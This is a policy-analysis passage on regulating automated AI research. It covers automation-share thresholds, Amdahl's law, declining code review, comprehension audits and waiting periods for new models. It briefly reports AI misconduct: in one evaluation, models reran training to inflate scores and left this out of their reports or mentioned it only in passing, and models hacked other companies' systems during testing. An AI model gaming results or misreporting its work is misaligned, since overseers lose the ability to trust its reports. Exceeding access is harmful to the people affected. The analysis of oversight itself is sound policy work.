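The economists' condition depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research, not on the automation share, so a developer with a share of 60% could meet the condition or not. The economists do ask companies to publish a different share, the fraction of technical advances that AI produced. That would be closer to what they need than a fraction of code or tasks, because it measures results.

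Evidence on whether progress has sped up is mixed so far. Fist and Khan, two of the IFP authors, point out that Anthropic's own data suggest its Mythos models started a steeper trend, whereas Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. The share of work led by Claude had risen by about 25 percentage points in the five months to August, according to GovAI. Under Amdahl's law, a change of that size would have only a modest effect on pace, so Epoch's result doesn't refute the first premise. It does suggest that the share can rise a lot without a visible change in pace.

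### What agents do with an open question

If the work that AI can't do limits the speed of research, it matters what that work is. Two 2026 studies gave agents a whole research problem instead of a well-defined task.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credit, further credit for computing, and internet access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded each result as they would a conference submission.

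The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like those of the human researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their credit unspent. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

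The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, and there were only two papers. Kirgis and colleagues concede both points but think the papers were too poor for bias to explain the rejections.

Epoch AI's InnovationEval uses a measured result instead of graders' judgement. In the test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way to train a model after its initial training run. The evaluators compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the evaluators accounted for how much it slowed training.

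Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training didn't match its result either. So models seem to struggle with carrying out good ideas as well as having them. InnovationEval has so far covered only one technique, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on it than models from a year earlier would have.

AI looks much stronger when a number defines success. Fist and Khan cite a project on an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic's models achieved an improvement of 97% in five to seven days, while two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar amount of time. Fist and Khan call the project open-ended, but Kirgis and colleagues list what appears to be the same experiment among the verifiable tasks, because a program scored each attempt. The disagreement matters for forecasts because the share of work left to humans could shrink quickly if most AI research can be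 turned into problems with a score. If choosing the score is itself the hard part, the need for human work could limit the pace of progress for much longer.

These results don't limit how high the automation share can go. A company's share rises when it hands research to agents, even if they do it badly.

### More code than progress

There is also a gap between activity and results inside companies. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates, some closer to the final product than others. Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a METR survey from early 2026, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. METR later estimated that Anthropic's overall rate of improvement was about twice what it had been a year before.

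The estimates cover different people and periods, so a ratio between them would not be reliable. But Amdahl's law shows how code output can rise eightfold while progress only doubles. If a team spent half its time writing code and now writes it eight times as fast, its work overall goes about 1.8 times as fast. A trigger based on lines of code would respond to the eightfold increase in code.

### Safety research and institutions

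Faster research is dangerous only if protection fails to keep up. Fist and Khan measure jumps in capability against the release of Claude Mythos, which was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. They can't rule out that automated research would bring jumps of that size every week or even every day. Software companies can use a new model to repair flaws before attackers have access to it. Fist and Khan doubt that this approach works for engineered viruses, where defenders would need protective equipment and other physical measures.

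AI can also speed up safety research. If automation doubles the pace of all AI research, safety research keeps up with capabilities research, but safety researchers have half as many months before each new capability arrives. It is unknown whether safety does keep pace, and Chan and colleagues warn that existing data may not show whether automation helps capabilities more than safety. Anthropic's computing figures are slight evidence that it helps safety more, since safety's share was about twice as high in AI-driven research as in AI research overall.

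There is still reason to expect an imbalance. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will help most where results are easy to check. A developer can easily check whether a model trains faster, but not whether it would deceive its users in a situation nobody has tested. Some safety problems can be scored, as the 97% result shows, and automation could bring rapid progress on those while progress on the others lags.

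The premise is stronger for institutions, because automating AI research doesn't make parliaments any faster. If a law takes 18 months to pass and research runs twice as fast as it does today, the field will make three years of progress at today's pace before the law passes. At ten times the speed, it will make 15 years of progress.

Institutions can also slow AI down. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If progress still depends on more computing, such opposition slows it.

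Faster progress inside AI companies might also take time to reach everyone else. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants disagreed about whether an AI good enough to automate AI research would be good at most other things. Some thought it obviously would be, while others expected it to need a lot of new data and trial and error before it could run a factory or develop a drug. If the second group is right, governments would have some time between the automation of research and its largest effects.

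### People in a position to notice faults

The third premise doesn't depend on research getting faster, so Amdahl's law doesn't weaken it. A share of 50% or 70% may provide some evidence about oversight even if it is a poor measure of pace.

A team of ten people might work 1,600 hours a month and carry out 100 experiments, or one for every 16 hours. If agents then added 900 experiments, AI would carry out 90% of the total. Even if all ten people spent every hour checking, they would have 1.6 hours for each experiment. The volume of work dilutes their attention. If agents had instead taken over 90 of the original 100 experiments, AI's share would also be 90%, but the team would still have 16 hours for each experiment.

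In InnovationEval, Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their internal records show that they recognised this would inflate the result. Fable 5 mentioned the repetitions only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them. Owen and Bye couldn't tell whether the models were cheating deliberately or were confused. Either way, the evaluators had to examine every result themselves, which takes up much of the time that an automated researcher should save.

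AI reviewers can do part of this work. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, automated reviews raised many of the objections that human experts later made. The agents added caveats to their papers and carried on as before, and nobody with the power to stop the research was reading the reviews.

A high share is a fair sign of weakening oversight where agents multiply the amount of work, but a poor one where a company moves its staff from doing research to checking it. It also doesn't show whether the remaining people understand what they check.

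### How much warning the share gives

A trigger has to be met before the harm occurs. Toner and colleagues call information about what happens inside AI companies a trailing indicator, because a company can hand a task to a model only once the model can do it. Tests of models' abilities give earlier evidence, but they measure performance under artificial conditions. Bodkin and colleagues also describe automation metrics as lagging.

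The most informative part of the share may also come last. Toner and colleagues arrange AI research as a ladder, with software engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. Full automation requires the top rungs, but they warn that there may be little evidence of progress there until shortly before full automation happens. They suggest measuring how long AI takes to get from one rung to the next, which a single percentage for all research would not show.

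It is hard to say how long a company would take to get from a middling share to a very high one. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. If Claude's share of led work followed such a curve through the two points that GovAI gives, 1% and then 26% five months later, it would go from 50% to 99% in about six and a half months, though two points are far too few for a forecast. METR's forecast of more than 99% automation by 2032 leaves room for several years of warning. A government that chose a 50% threshold wouldn't know whether it would get months or years of warning.

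Some harms can also occur no matter how much of the research is done by AI. According to Fist and Khan, the OpenAI models that hacked into other companies' systems in July 2026 did so during training and internal testing. The danger came from what the models could do and how poorly OpenAI had contained them. A developer whose staff did all of their research without AI could have had the same accident with an equally capable model.

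### Why the experts disagree

More data might not settle whether these premises hold. Toner and colleagues found that the workshop's participants often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently. In one picture, AI takes over more and more of the research, the gains compound, and human involvement falls towards zero. In another, AI takes over just as much, but each round of research yields too little to keep progress accelerating, and capabilities level off.

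In a third picture, which follows Amdahl's law, a few tasks that AI can't do limit the overall pace. In the fourth, which the workshop report calls the "expanding pie", people keep finding new kinds of necessary work that AI can't yet do. Research may move very fast in this picture, but people remain central to it.

A company's report next year of a 60% share would fit all four. Someone who expects an explosion would say the share was climbing as predicted. Someone who expects a plateau would say that AI had taken over the tasks that are easy to describe and check, and would soon run out of them. Toner and colleagues give the example of models that struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. One side saw this as a sign of limited intelligence, and the other as a software problem that would soon go away.

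*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found the same divisions among 25 researchers interviewed in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. (Bodkin and colleagues count 14, based on one of the study's charts.) Researchers at frontier developers took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. That might reflect what they see at work, or the views that led them to work there.

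The interviewees don't represent the whole field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some of them by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, and asked early participants to recommend others. The interviews also predate most of the rise in Claude's share. The interviews are more useful for their arguments than for how many interviewees took each side.

The participants were split on whether governments should set red lines, which the study defined as limits that should lead to a big response when crossed. One researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues objected that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. An automation share has this problem. An inspector can check whether AI did half of a company's tasks, but the company could cross that line years before any explosion, or without one ever following.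 No inspector can check whether progress is about to run out of control, which is what people actually fear.

### The case for an imperfect signal

Supporters of tracking the share can accept most of these objections. The workshop's participants disagreed about where automation leads but agreed that collecting indicators of it would be highly valuable, mainly because a large acceleration could happen inside a company without outsiders noticing until it affected them. Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, including many who disliked red lines, also favoured measures that make AI development more transparent.

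Strict disclosure rules could leave the government knowing less. Some of the workshop's participants had worked in government and had found AI companies willing to share information informally. Strict rules might put the companies' lawyers in charge of what to share.

How good the signal needs to be depends on what happens when a company crosses the threshold. Suppose that ten of 100 companies are heading for a dangerous acceleration, and that nine of those ten cross a 50% threshold, along with 54 of the 90 harmless ones. One in seven of the companies above the threshold would be dangerous, compared with one in ten of all the companies. With a 95% threshold, seven dangerous companies and nine harmless ones might cross. Nearly half of the companies above the threshold would then be dangerous, but it would miss the other three dangerous ones and leave much less time to deal with the seven.

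The numbers are invented, but any real threshold involves the same trade-off. At 50%, the law would burden six harmless companies for every dangerous one it caught. That could be acceptable if the law required a more detailed report or an inspection, but it would be very hard to defend if the law ordered companies to stop research.

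## Whether crossing a threshold should require human supervision

Requiring humans to supervise automated research would burden a company more than requiring an extra report, but less than ordering it to stop. Whether the requirement is worth imposing on companies that may turn out to be harmless depends on what the supervisors would have to do.

### What the law could require

The most literal supervision requirement would have a person approve each change before it takes effect. At Cedar, the imaginary developer whose agents made 300 unreviewed changes in a week, reviewing each change for 20 minutes would take 100 hours, or 2.5% of the staff's working time. If the agents made ten times as many changes, review would take the staff a quarter of their time.

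Sign-off at fixed stages takes much less time. A person might have to approve the start of a large training run, the first internal use of a new model and its release, while agents work without approval in between. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies list what AI systems may do with each level of human approval, including none. A law could set minimum levels for the most serious actions. But by the time a person signs off, a fault from six weeks earlier may lie beneath thousands of later changes.

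The law could also hold a named person accountable for each piece of research. Bodkin and colleagues point out that rules for nuclear operators, drug makers and financial statements already require certification of particular people or what they know. They also cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked more and deferred less to automated advice. But the named person risks becoming a scapegoat for a system that nobody in that position could understand or control.

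A rule could require a minimum amount of human review, such as one change in three, or ten hours of checking for every 1,000 hours that agents run. Chan and colleagues list minimum human involvement among the questions policymakers may have to decide, but they don't suggest a level.

Someone who doesn't understand the work could satisfy any of these duties. The law could therefore require proof that staff understand what they approve, which would be harder to fake but also harder to test.

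The nearest legal model is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems such as those that screen job applicants. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the people who oversee such a system must be able to spot anomalies, interpret its output, guard against trusting it too much, and override or disregard it. Article 14 also requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's capabilities and limits, though Bodkin and colleagues note that it doesn't clearly specify how much they must understand. Mitchell and her co-authors add that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at every decision.

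Article 14 applies according to what a system is for, so it covers a hiring system whether the system handles 1% of the applications or all of them. A duty triggered by the automation share would not cover the same activity until that share reached the threshold. Lawmakers who followed Article 14 would identify the kinds of AI research that need supervision and require it from the first task AI does.

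### The case for a duty

The case for supervision starts with what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow the gap. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to check results, and AI tools can help them do it. But automation also produces more to check, leaves fewer people with first-hand knowledge of the code, and may yield results that are harder to understand. A company can use the time it saves to make models more capable instead of checking results.

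Data from Bodkin and colleagues show that code review has thinned in open-source AI projects. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026, across 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations. In the later period, the median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early rate for changes with no sign of AI use, and to 36% for changes with such signs.

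The share of changes that a person formally reviewed was more stable. It stayed near 80% for changes with no sign of AI use. For changes made with AI, it was typically about eight points lower, but weighting projects by number of contributors instead of number of changes removes that gap. Formal review by a person fell most among accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a quarter, usually with automated tools. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and under 30% in 2026, while the accounts' share of all merged changes tripled to 15%. In projects that were active throughout, the reviewed share of these accounts' changes fell less, to about 40%.

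So people still open most changes but comment on much less of the code. Three times the code with less than half the comments per line comes to roughly the same number of comments as before, or somewhat more. This calculation is crude because the two figures cover different groups of people, but it suggests that reviewers are overloaded and have not given up. The researchers could also detect AI use only where a tool had left a label, so their comparison group must include plenty of code that AI wrote.

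Remarks by staff at frontier developers suggest that human review has declined further there than in open-source projects. A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read another's output, and that people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described a series of steps by which organisations adopt AI. He put Anthropic on the third step, where people deal only with exceptions, and said the company was pushing towards the fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents itself.

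Competition makes it hard for one company to reverse this alone. A developer that reviews less can move faster, and its rivals see its new models but not the review it skipped. Every developer might prefer that they all review carefully, yet still cut its own review. A duty that bound them all would remove that reason for cutting it. Bodkin and colleagues expect the same pressure to weaken voluntary audits, and consider an external mandate the best protection.

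The argument for attaching the duty to a threshold is that people usually understand work they do themselves. When AI leads 5% of the tasks, most of the company's knowledge comes from its staff doing ordinary work, and requiring formal proof of that knowledge would mostly add paperwork. As AI's share grows, staff learn less this way, so the company has to make a deliberate effort to understand the work.

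### Approval without understanding

Critics reply that automation leaves the people the law would rely on less able to supervise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine does more, its operators get less practice and know less about its current state, so they are poorly prepared to step in when it matters most.

Mitchell and colleagues think this now applies to AI agents. Agents repeatedly ask for permission to continue, and users who keep clicking "yes" stop paying attention to what they are approving. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is right because it passes its tests. If developers use people's approvals to train later models, careless approvals can reinforce the wrong behaviour in those models.

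*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether using AI affects what programmers understand. According to Anthropic's account of the work, 52 mostly junior software engineers wrote two features with an unfamiliar programming library. One group had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request, and the other did not. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors.

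Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who handed over all the coding averaged 39%, while two who let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood it averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own methods, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway.

The novices in the experiment were learning something new and took a quiz straight afterwards. A senior researcher checking changes to code she has known for years is in a stronger position. But agents also use methods their supervisors don't know, and then the supervisor is a learner too. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing.

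This is strong evidence against a duty that consists of approvals, but much weaker evidence against supervision in general, because supervision works better under some conditions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend interrupting people only at points that matter, rotating reviewers, teaching them to recognise fatigue, and giving them regular practice at the underlying work. An inspector could check that a company has a rotation policy, but would have to question the reviewers to find out whether they understood what they were reviewing.

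### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term Cognitive Integrity Threshold for the minimum a person must still understand for their oversight to be meaningful. Below it, a person can still approve an AI system's work but can no longer govern it.

They divide the minimum into three abilities. The first is to test an output instead of accepting it because it sounds right. The second is to rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure without AI. The third is to recognise when the work should stop because evidence is missing or the risk is too high. A person who lacks one of these can't make up for it with the others. Programmers wouldn't need to remember a language's exact syntax, but they would need to know which assumptions the code depends on and how it can fail.

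Lin and colleagues propose checking these abilities periodically with the AI switched off. Programmers might have to find a planted bug or trace the cause of a past failure. If they couldn't, the organisation would have to redesign the work, bring in a second reviewer or move responsibility to people who can handle it.

The idea has weaknesses as a basis for law. Lin and colleagues give no number for the minimum, which would differ between jobs, and they say the idea isn't a regulatory proposal. They expect oversight to collapse abruptly once understanding drops too low. That is plausible, since a gap in knowledge may do no harm until something unusual happens, but they infer it from earlier research on automation and don't measure where the collapse occurs. They also warn that checks become a formality when an organisation rewards speed, because staff learn how little they can write and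 still pass.

### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure with consequences, which they call a comprehension audit. It includes the interviews that can reveal when someone approved material without reading it.

The auditors work inside the company and can follow its code changes, experiments and planned releases. First, they choose a contribution, either at random or because of a warning sign, such as a team's output tripling while review comments per line fall. They study the code and records before telling the team, then meet with the team soon afterward so that it has little time to cram.

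Random choice makes it possible to say how many audits are enough. If staff can't explain a fraction *f* of the contributions, the chance that *n* audits find at least one failure is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the contributions would fail an audit, auditing 17 of them gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits.

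The meeting is an oral examination of up to about 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display its work but not to answer questions. Auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail, and follow up on the answers. At least one team member must understand each important aspect, but nobody has to understand them all. Auditors assess what the team understood when it approved the work, so members must say if they learned something afterwards.

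The required depth comes in three tiers:

| Tier | What it covers | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the code, and how the team worked and made decisions | Thorough answers from at least one person |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results | Good knowledge and reasonable care |
| Limited | What happens inside the model, and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field in general knows |

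The lowest tier requires researchers to be able to explain what they did to a model, but not why it behaves as it does. The objection that nobody fully understands modern AI models therefore doesn't apply to this tier.

The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. In one of Bodkin and colleagues' invented examples, a team has built a system that runs many training experiments and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says the system excludes any run that stops early, but a colleague opens the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with typical values, so an unfinished model could win. Nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, even though a reviewer had looked at every change.

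In the other example, an engineer got an odd test result, reran the test and reported only the second result. She can't justify leaving out the first. Her team still passes the audit, which tests understanding rather than the quality of the research, because she knows what she did and what remains unexplained. The auditors only recommend more rigour.

If a team fails, it can't release anything that depends on the contribution, even internally, until it has fixed the gap and the auditors have verified the fix. The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in place during the appeal. If a unit fails repeatedly, or fails on a critical system, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. Individuals aren't supposed to suffer for a failure, since people who fear for their jobs have more reason to bluff.

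Nobody has tried this at a frontier developer. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, with two full-time auditors and no binding consequences. The pilot would show whether two auditors give the same grades, which they would have to do before a grade could stop a release. It might not show whether the audits work, because if every team passed, the staff might understand their research well or the questions might be too easy.

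One failure in 17 random audits is enough to prompt a closer look, but it is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from well under 1% to nearly 30%. Audits also guard only against research that the people in charge no longer understand, not against people who fully understand a dangerous project and knowingly take a bad risk. Few independent auditors have the necessary expertise, and those who do often depend on developers for access or income.

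### The cost in speed

Human supervision takes time, and each hour of it holds up more work when AI speeds up research. Anthropic expects human review to slow AI development if people can't keep up with Claude, but doesn't estimate by how much. Amdahl's law gives a rough idea, since it relates the speedup of a whole process to the share of the work that isn't sped up.

In the earlier example, AI cut a 100-day project to 28 days by doing 80 days of the work ten times as fast. Ten days of mandatory review would lengthen the project to 38 days and reduce the speed-up from 3.6 times to 2.6. If AI did 95 days of the work, the same review would lengthen the project from 14.5 days to 24.5 and reduce the speed-up from 6.9 times to 4.1. Developers would lose about a quarter of the speed-up in the first case and two-fifths in the second, so they will resist the review requirement most when they have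 automated the largest share of their work.

Some supporters of the duty would welcome the delay, because it gives safety researchers and governments more time. Those who want supervision without the delay can let AI do part of the checking. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website and found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them. That is a real gain, because these bugs had got past the checks in use at the time. But automated review would have missed the rest, and it does nothing to keep people informed.

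Sampling takes far less time than reviewing everything. The proposed pilot would take about 150 hours of the developer's staff time, not counting the time needed to give auditors access and training. For a company with 1,000 researchers, that is about 0.03% of their working hours over three months. Most of the extra work would come from staff taking more care in order to pass, which is the purpose of the duty.

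### Firms outside the rule and firms just below it

A company that doesn't have to supervise its agents has an advantage over one that does. Among companies under the same law, this advantage is limited, because a rival below the threshold has less automation to benefit from and would have to supervise its agents too if it crossed the threshold.

Developers in countries without such a law are a bigger problem, as they are for any binding limit. Small groups could also escape the law. Open-source projects have already run research loops in which nobody reviews the intermediate results. Bodkin and colleagues consider these a lesser threat for now, because dangerous self-improvement needs the best models and enormous computing power. Needing these resources also makes it harder for a developer to hide an unsupervised project from its own auditors.

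A sharp threshold also gives companies just below it a reason to avoid or evade supervision. Suppose supervision is required once AI leads 50% of a company's research tasks, and that it reduces research output by 10%. If a company at 49% handed a few more tasks to AI, it would gain 2% in output but trigger supervision, leaving its output about 8% lower overall. It would therefore stay at 49%, or hand over the tasks and record them as something else.

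If a developer did cut back on AI-led research, it might hand the wrong tasks back to people. A developer where AI leads 510 of 1,000 tasks needs to return only 11 of them to drop below 50%. Managers would look for tasks whose delay costs the least money, and safety research is an obvious candidate. The law would then slow the research meant to make automation safer.

Leaving safety research out of the share would remove that incentive but create an incentive to label other work as safety research, and much research can pass as such. A study of why a model makes mistakes, for example, may also make it more capable. Safety research done by agents also needs supervision, because a faulty safety test can let a dangerous model through.

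A sliding scale would be better than a sharp threshold. The law could require no extra review at a share of 20%, review of every AI-led task at 80%, and a proportionate amount in between. The developer that returned 11 tasks to people would then lower its required review only from about 52% of AI-led tasks to 50%, so it would have little reason to return them. Errors in measuring the share would also matter less. A mistake of four percentage points would change the required review by about seven points, whereas under a sharp threshold it could determine whether the company had any duty.

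### Supervision below the threshold

Even a sliding scale has to start at some level of automation, and some research may need supervision long before that level. In 2026, agents at leading developers caused serious security incidents while those companies were still well short of full automation. Bodkin and colleagues note that the developers had not yet released the models involved, so rules that apply only after release would also have come too late.

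The share is an average over all of a company's work, so it gives little information about the company's most dangerous task. Article 14 of the EU AI Act handles this better because it bases the requirement for supervision on what a system does.

A threshold can still be useful as an addition to a basic duty of human supervision for every frontier developer. That duty would cover the most serious actions, such as starting a large training run or giving agents access to outside systems, whatever share of the company's AI research is done by AI. The share would then determine how much supervision was also required for the company's ordinary research.

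### Careful review at 60%, none at 20%

Two more imaginary developers show why that basic duty matters. Each completes 1,000 research tasks a month. At Dogwood, AI leads 600 of them, and experienced staff review every one. At Elm, AI leads 200, and nobody reviews them. A law with a 50% threshold would require supervision at Dogwood, which already has it, but not at Elm.

Suppose that one AI-led task in 20 contains a serious fault. Dogwood's agents then produce 30 faults a month and Elm's produce ten. If Dogwood's reviewers catch 90% of the faults, three get through, while all ten get through at Elm, which the law doesn't cover.

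The duty is still useful at Dogwood, where reviewers need to catch two-thirds of the faults just to match Elm. If competition led Dogwood to cut back its review until it caught only half, 15 faults a month would get through, and with no review, 30 would. A high share makes a company more dependent on the quality of its supervision, which is a good reason to stop it from quietly dropping supervision but not a reason to exempt Elm.

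Lawmakers could lower the threshold to 15% to cover both companies, but that would also catch developers whose staff closely follow a modest amount of AI work. Comprehension audits would distinguish the two kinds of company at little cost. If Elm's staff couldn't explain half of their contributions, four random audits would find at least one failure 94% of the time. Every frontier developer could have a few audits a year, with more for companies with a high AI share and still more for those that fail. Dogwood would face more audits than Elm at first, but would pass them if its review is as careful as it claims.

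## Other triggers that could serve the same purpose

Automated research becomes dangerous in four steps: a model becomes able to do research, a company hands research over to it, progress speeds up, and the faster progress yields models that can do serious harm. An automation share measures only the second step, so a trigger based on it would miss Elm, the imaginary developer that gives its agents just a fifth of its tasks but reviews none of their work. Other triggers measure a different step, or restrict what a company may do at that step.

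### How much faster research goes

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where two years' progress happens in one. Rodriguez explains that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. A law could require human supervision at the same threshold.

To measure the speed-up, an analyst needs a test score for every model the company has built, including unreleased ones. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The analyst plots the scores against time and divides the recent slope by the earlier one. For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year until October 2025 and have risen by 19 points a year since, the speed-up is 1.9. These point values are invented, but 1.9 is METR's actual estimate, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives its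 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic's speed-up could be as low as 1.5 or as high as 2.8, so whether a threshold of 2 would cover the company depends on who bears the burden of proof. The law would cover Anthropic if the company had to show that its speed-up is below 2, but not if the regulator had to show that it is above 2.

A law would also have to specify whether it counts the whole speed-up or only the part that AI causes. If research goes twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. Anthropic would then be at the threshold if the law counted the whole speed-up, but below it if the law counted only AI's part.

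The measured speed-up depends just as much on the choice of baseline. According to Infobae, METR cautions that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look faster than it is. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

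Anthropic has publicly reported staying below the threshold. The August risk report put the speed-up under 2, and the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model in September 2026, also found the threshold not met. thezvi gives the card's estimate as at least 1.5, which doesn't rule out 2. The card for Haiku 5.5 reported 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Given METR's doubts about the July models, the September finding is weak evidence that Anthropic was still below its threshold.

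A measured speed-up does best on one of the four tests for a trigger, following the risk, at least where the risk comes from pace. It doesn't register a loss of oversight at a company whose research hasn't sped up. Comparing firms is harder, because each firm's speed-up is measured against its own earlier pace. A developer that used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 20 has a speed-up of 2, while one that went from 16 to 20 has a speed-up of 1.25, though both now advance at the same rate. An industry-wide baseline would fix that.

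A company could also lower its figure by leaving its best internal models out of the calculation, as the gap between 1.7 and 1.9 suggests. This trigger also gives little warning, because the slope becomes clear only months after research has sped up.

### What a model can do in research

Regulators would get earlier notice from a threshold based on a model's ability to do AI research, because they can test the model before a company relies on it. The large developers already have such thresholds in their safety frameworks, though each company wrote its own.

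The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model is "High" if its help is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. Signs of that would be an agent better than human research scientists, or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, according to the technology news site Diario TI.

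The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. A model reaches one if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the other if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that does AI research, at about the same cost.

Some of these are in effect speed-up thresholds, as is Anthropic's. OpenAI's fivefold figure is higher than Anthropic's twofold one, so the same acceleration could cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Thresholds based on ability are also hard to compare, because whether an AI is "as useful as a mid-career engineer" depends on the engineer, the task and the judge.

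A common set of tests, run by a government body, would remove much of that difference. The tests could resemble the study that gave agents unpublished research problems, though these are expensive and need experts to grade the results. A developer that wanted a lower score could also have its model tested without the tools its researchers use.

A trigger based on models' research ability would give early warning of risk, but it would also cause false alarms. A law that required supervision once a company's models could choose experiments would cover Alder, even though people still choose the experiments there. Covering Alder this early is reasonable if the supervision is light, since Alder could start working like Birch within weeks.

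### A wait before a new model joins the research

The newest proposal is for "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement," one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). As Diario TI describes the speed limit, a developer that had trained a much more capable model could not use it to advance later frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the period, and safety work would be exempt. The limit would not depend on how much research AI does.

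Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker. The wait would also give people time to study a new model before using it in the research.

Anthropic already applies a shorter wait to itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to improve future models (The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately working on its successor (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). He also describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, so the company could drop them.

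A waiting period needs no automation share because its effect adjusts by itself. During the wait, researchers carry on with the previous model. Let *W* be the length of the wait in days, and *k* the number of times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. The old model's *W* days of work would have taken the new model only W/k days, so

delay = W × (1 − 1/k)

as long as the next model would take more than *W* days to build with the old one.

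If the new model makes research 1.2 times as fast, a 90-day wait delays the next model by 15 days. The delay rises to 45 days if research becomes twice as fast, and to 81 days if it becomes ten times as fast. The rule would therefore barely slow a company that uses little AI in its research, but a company close to an intelligence explosion would lose almost the full 90 days with every generation. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the next model by a week if the new model doubled the pace of research.

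The wait adds little oversight, though. Birch could let the old model run all of its research for the full 90 days without anyone reading the results. The rule gives people time to study the new model, but a law would have to require them to do so.

A rule that makes much more capable models wait would also need definitions, as a share does, starting with "much more capable". Suppose the law covers any model that scores at least five points higher than its predecessor on a common index. A developer could train four models in a row, each scoring three points higher than the last, and none would have to wait, even though the fourth would score 12 points higher than the model before the first. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait.

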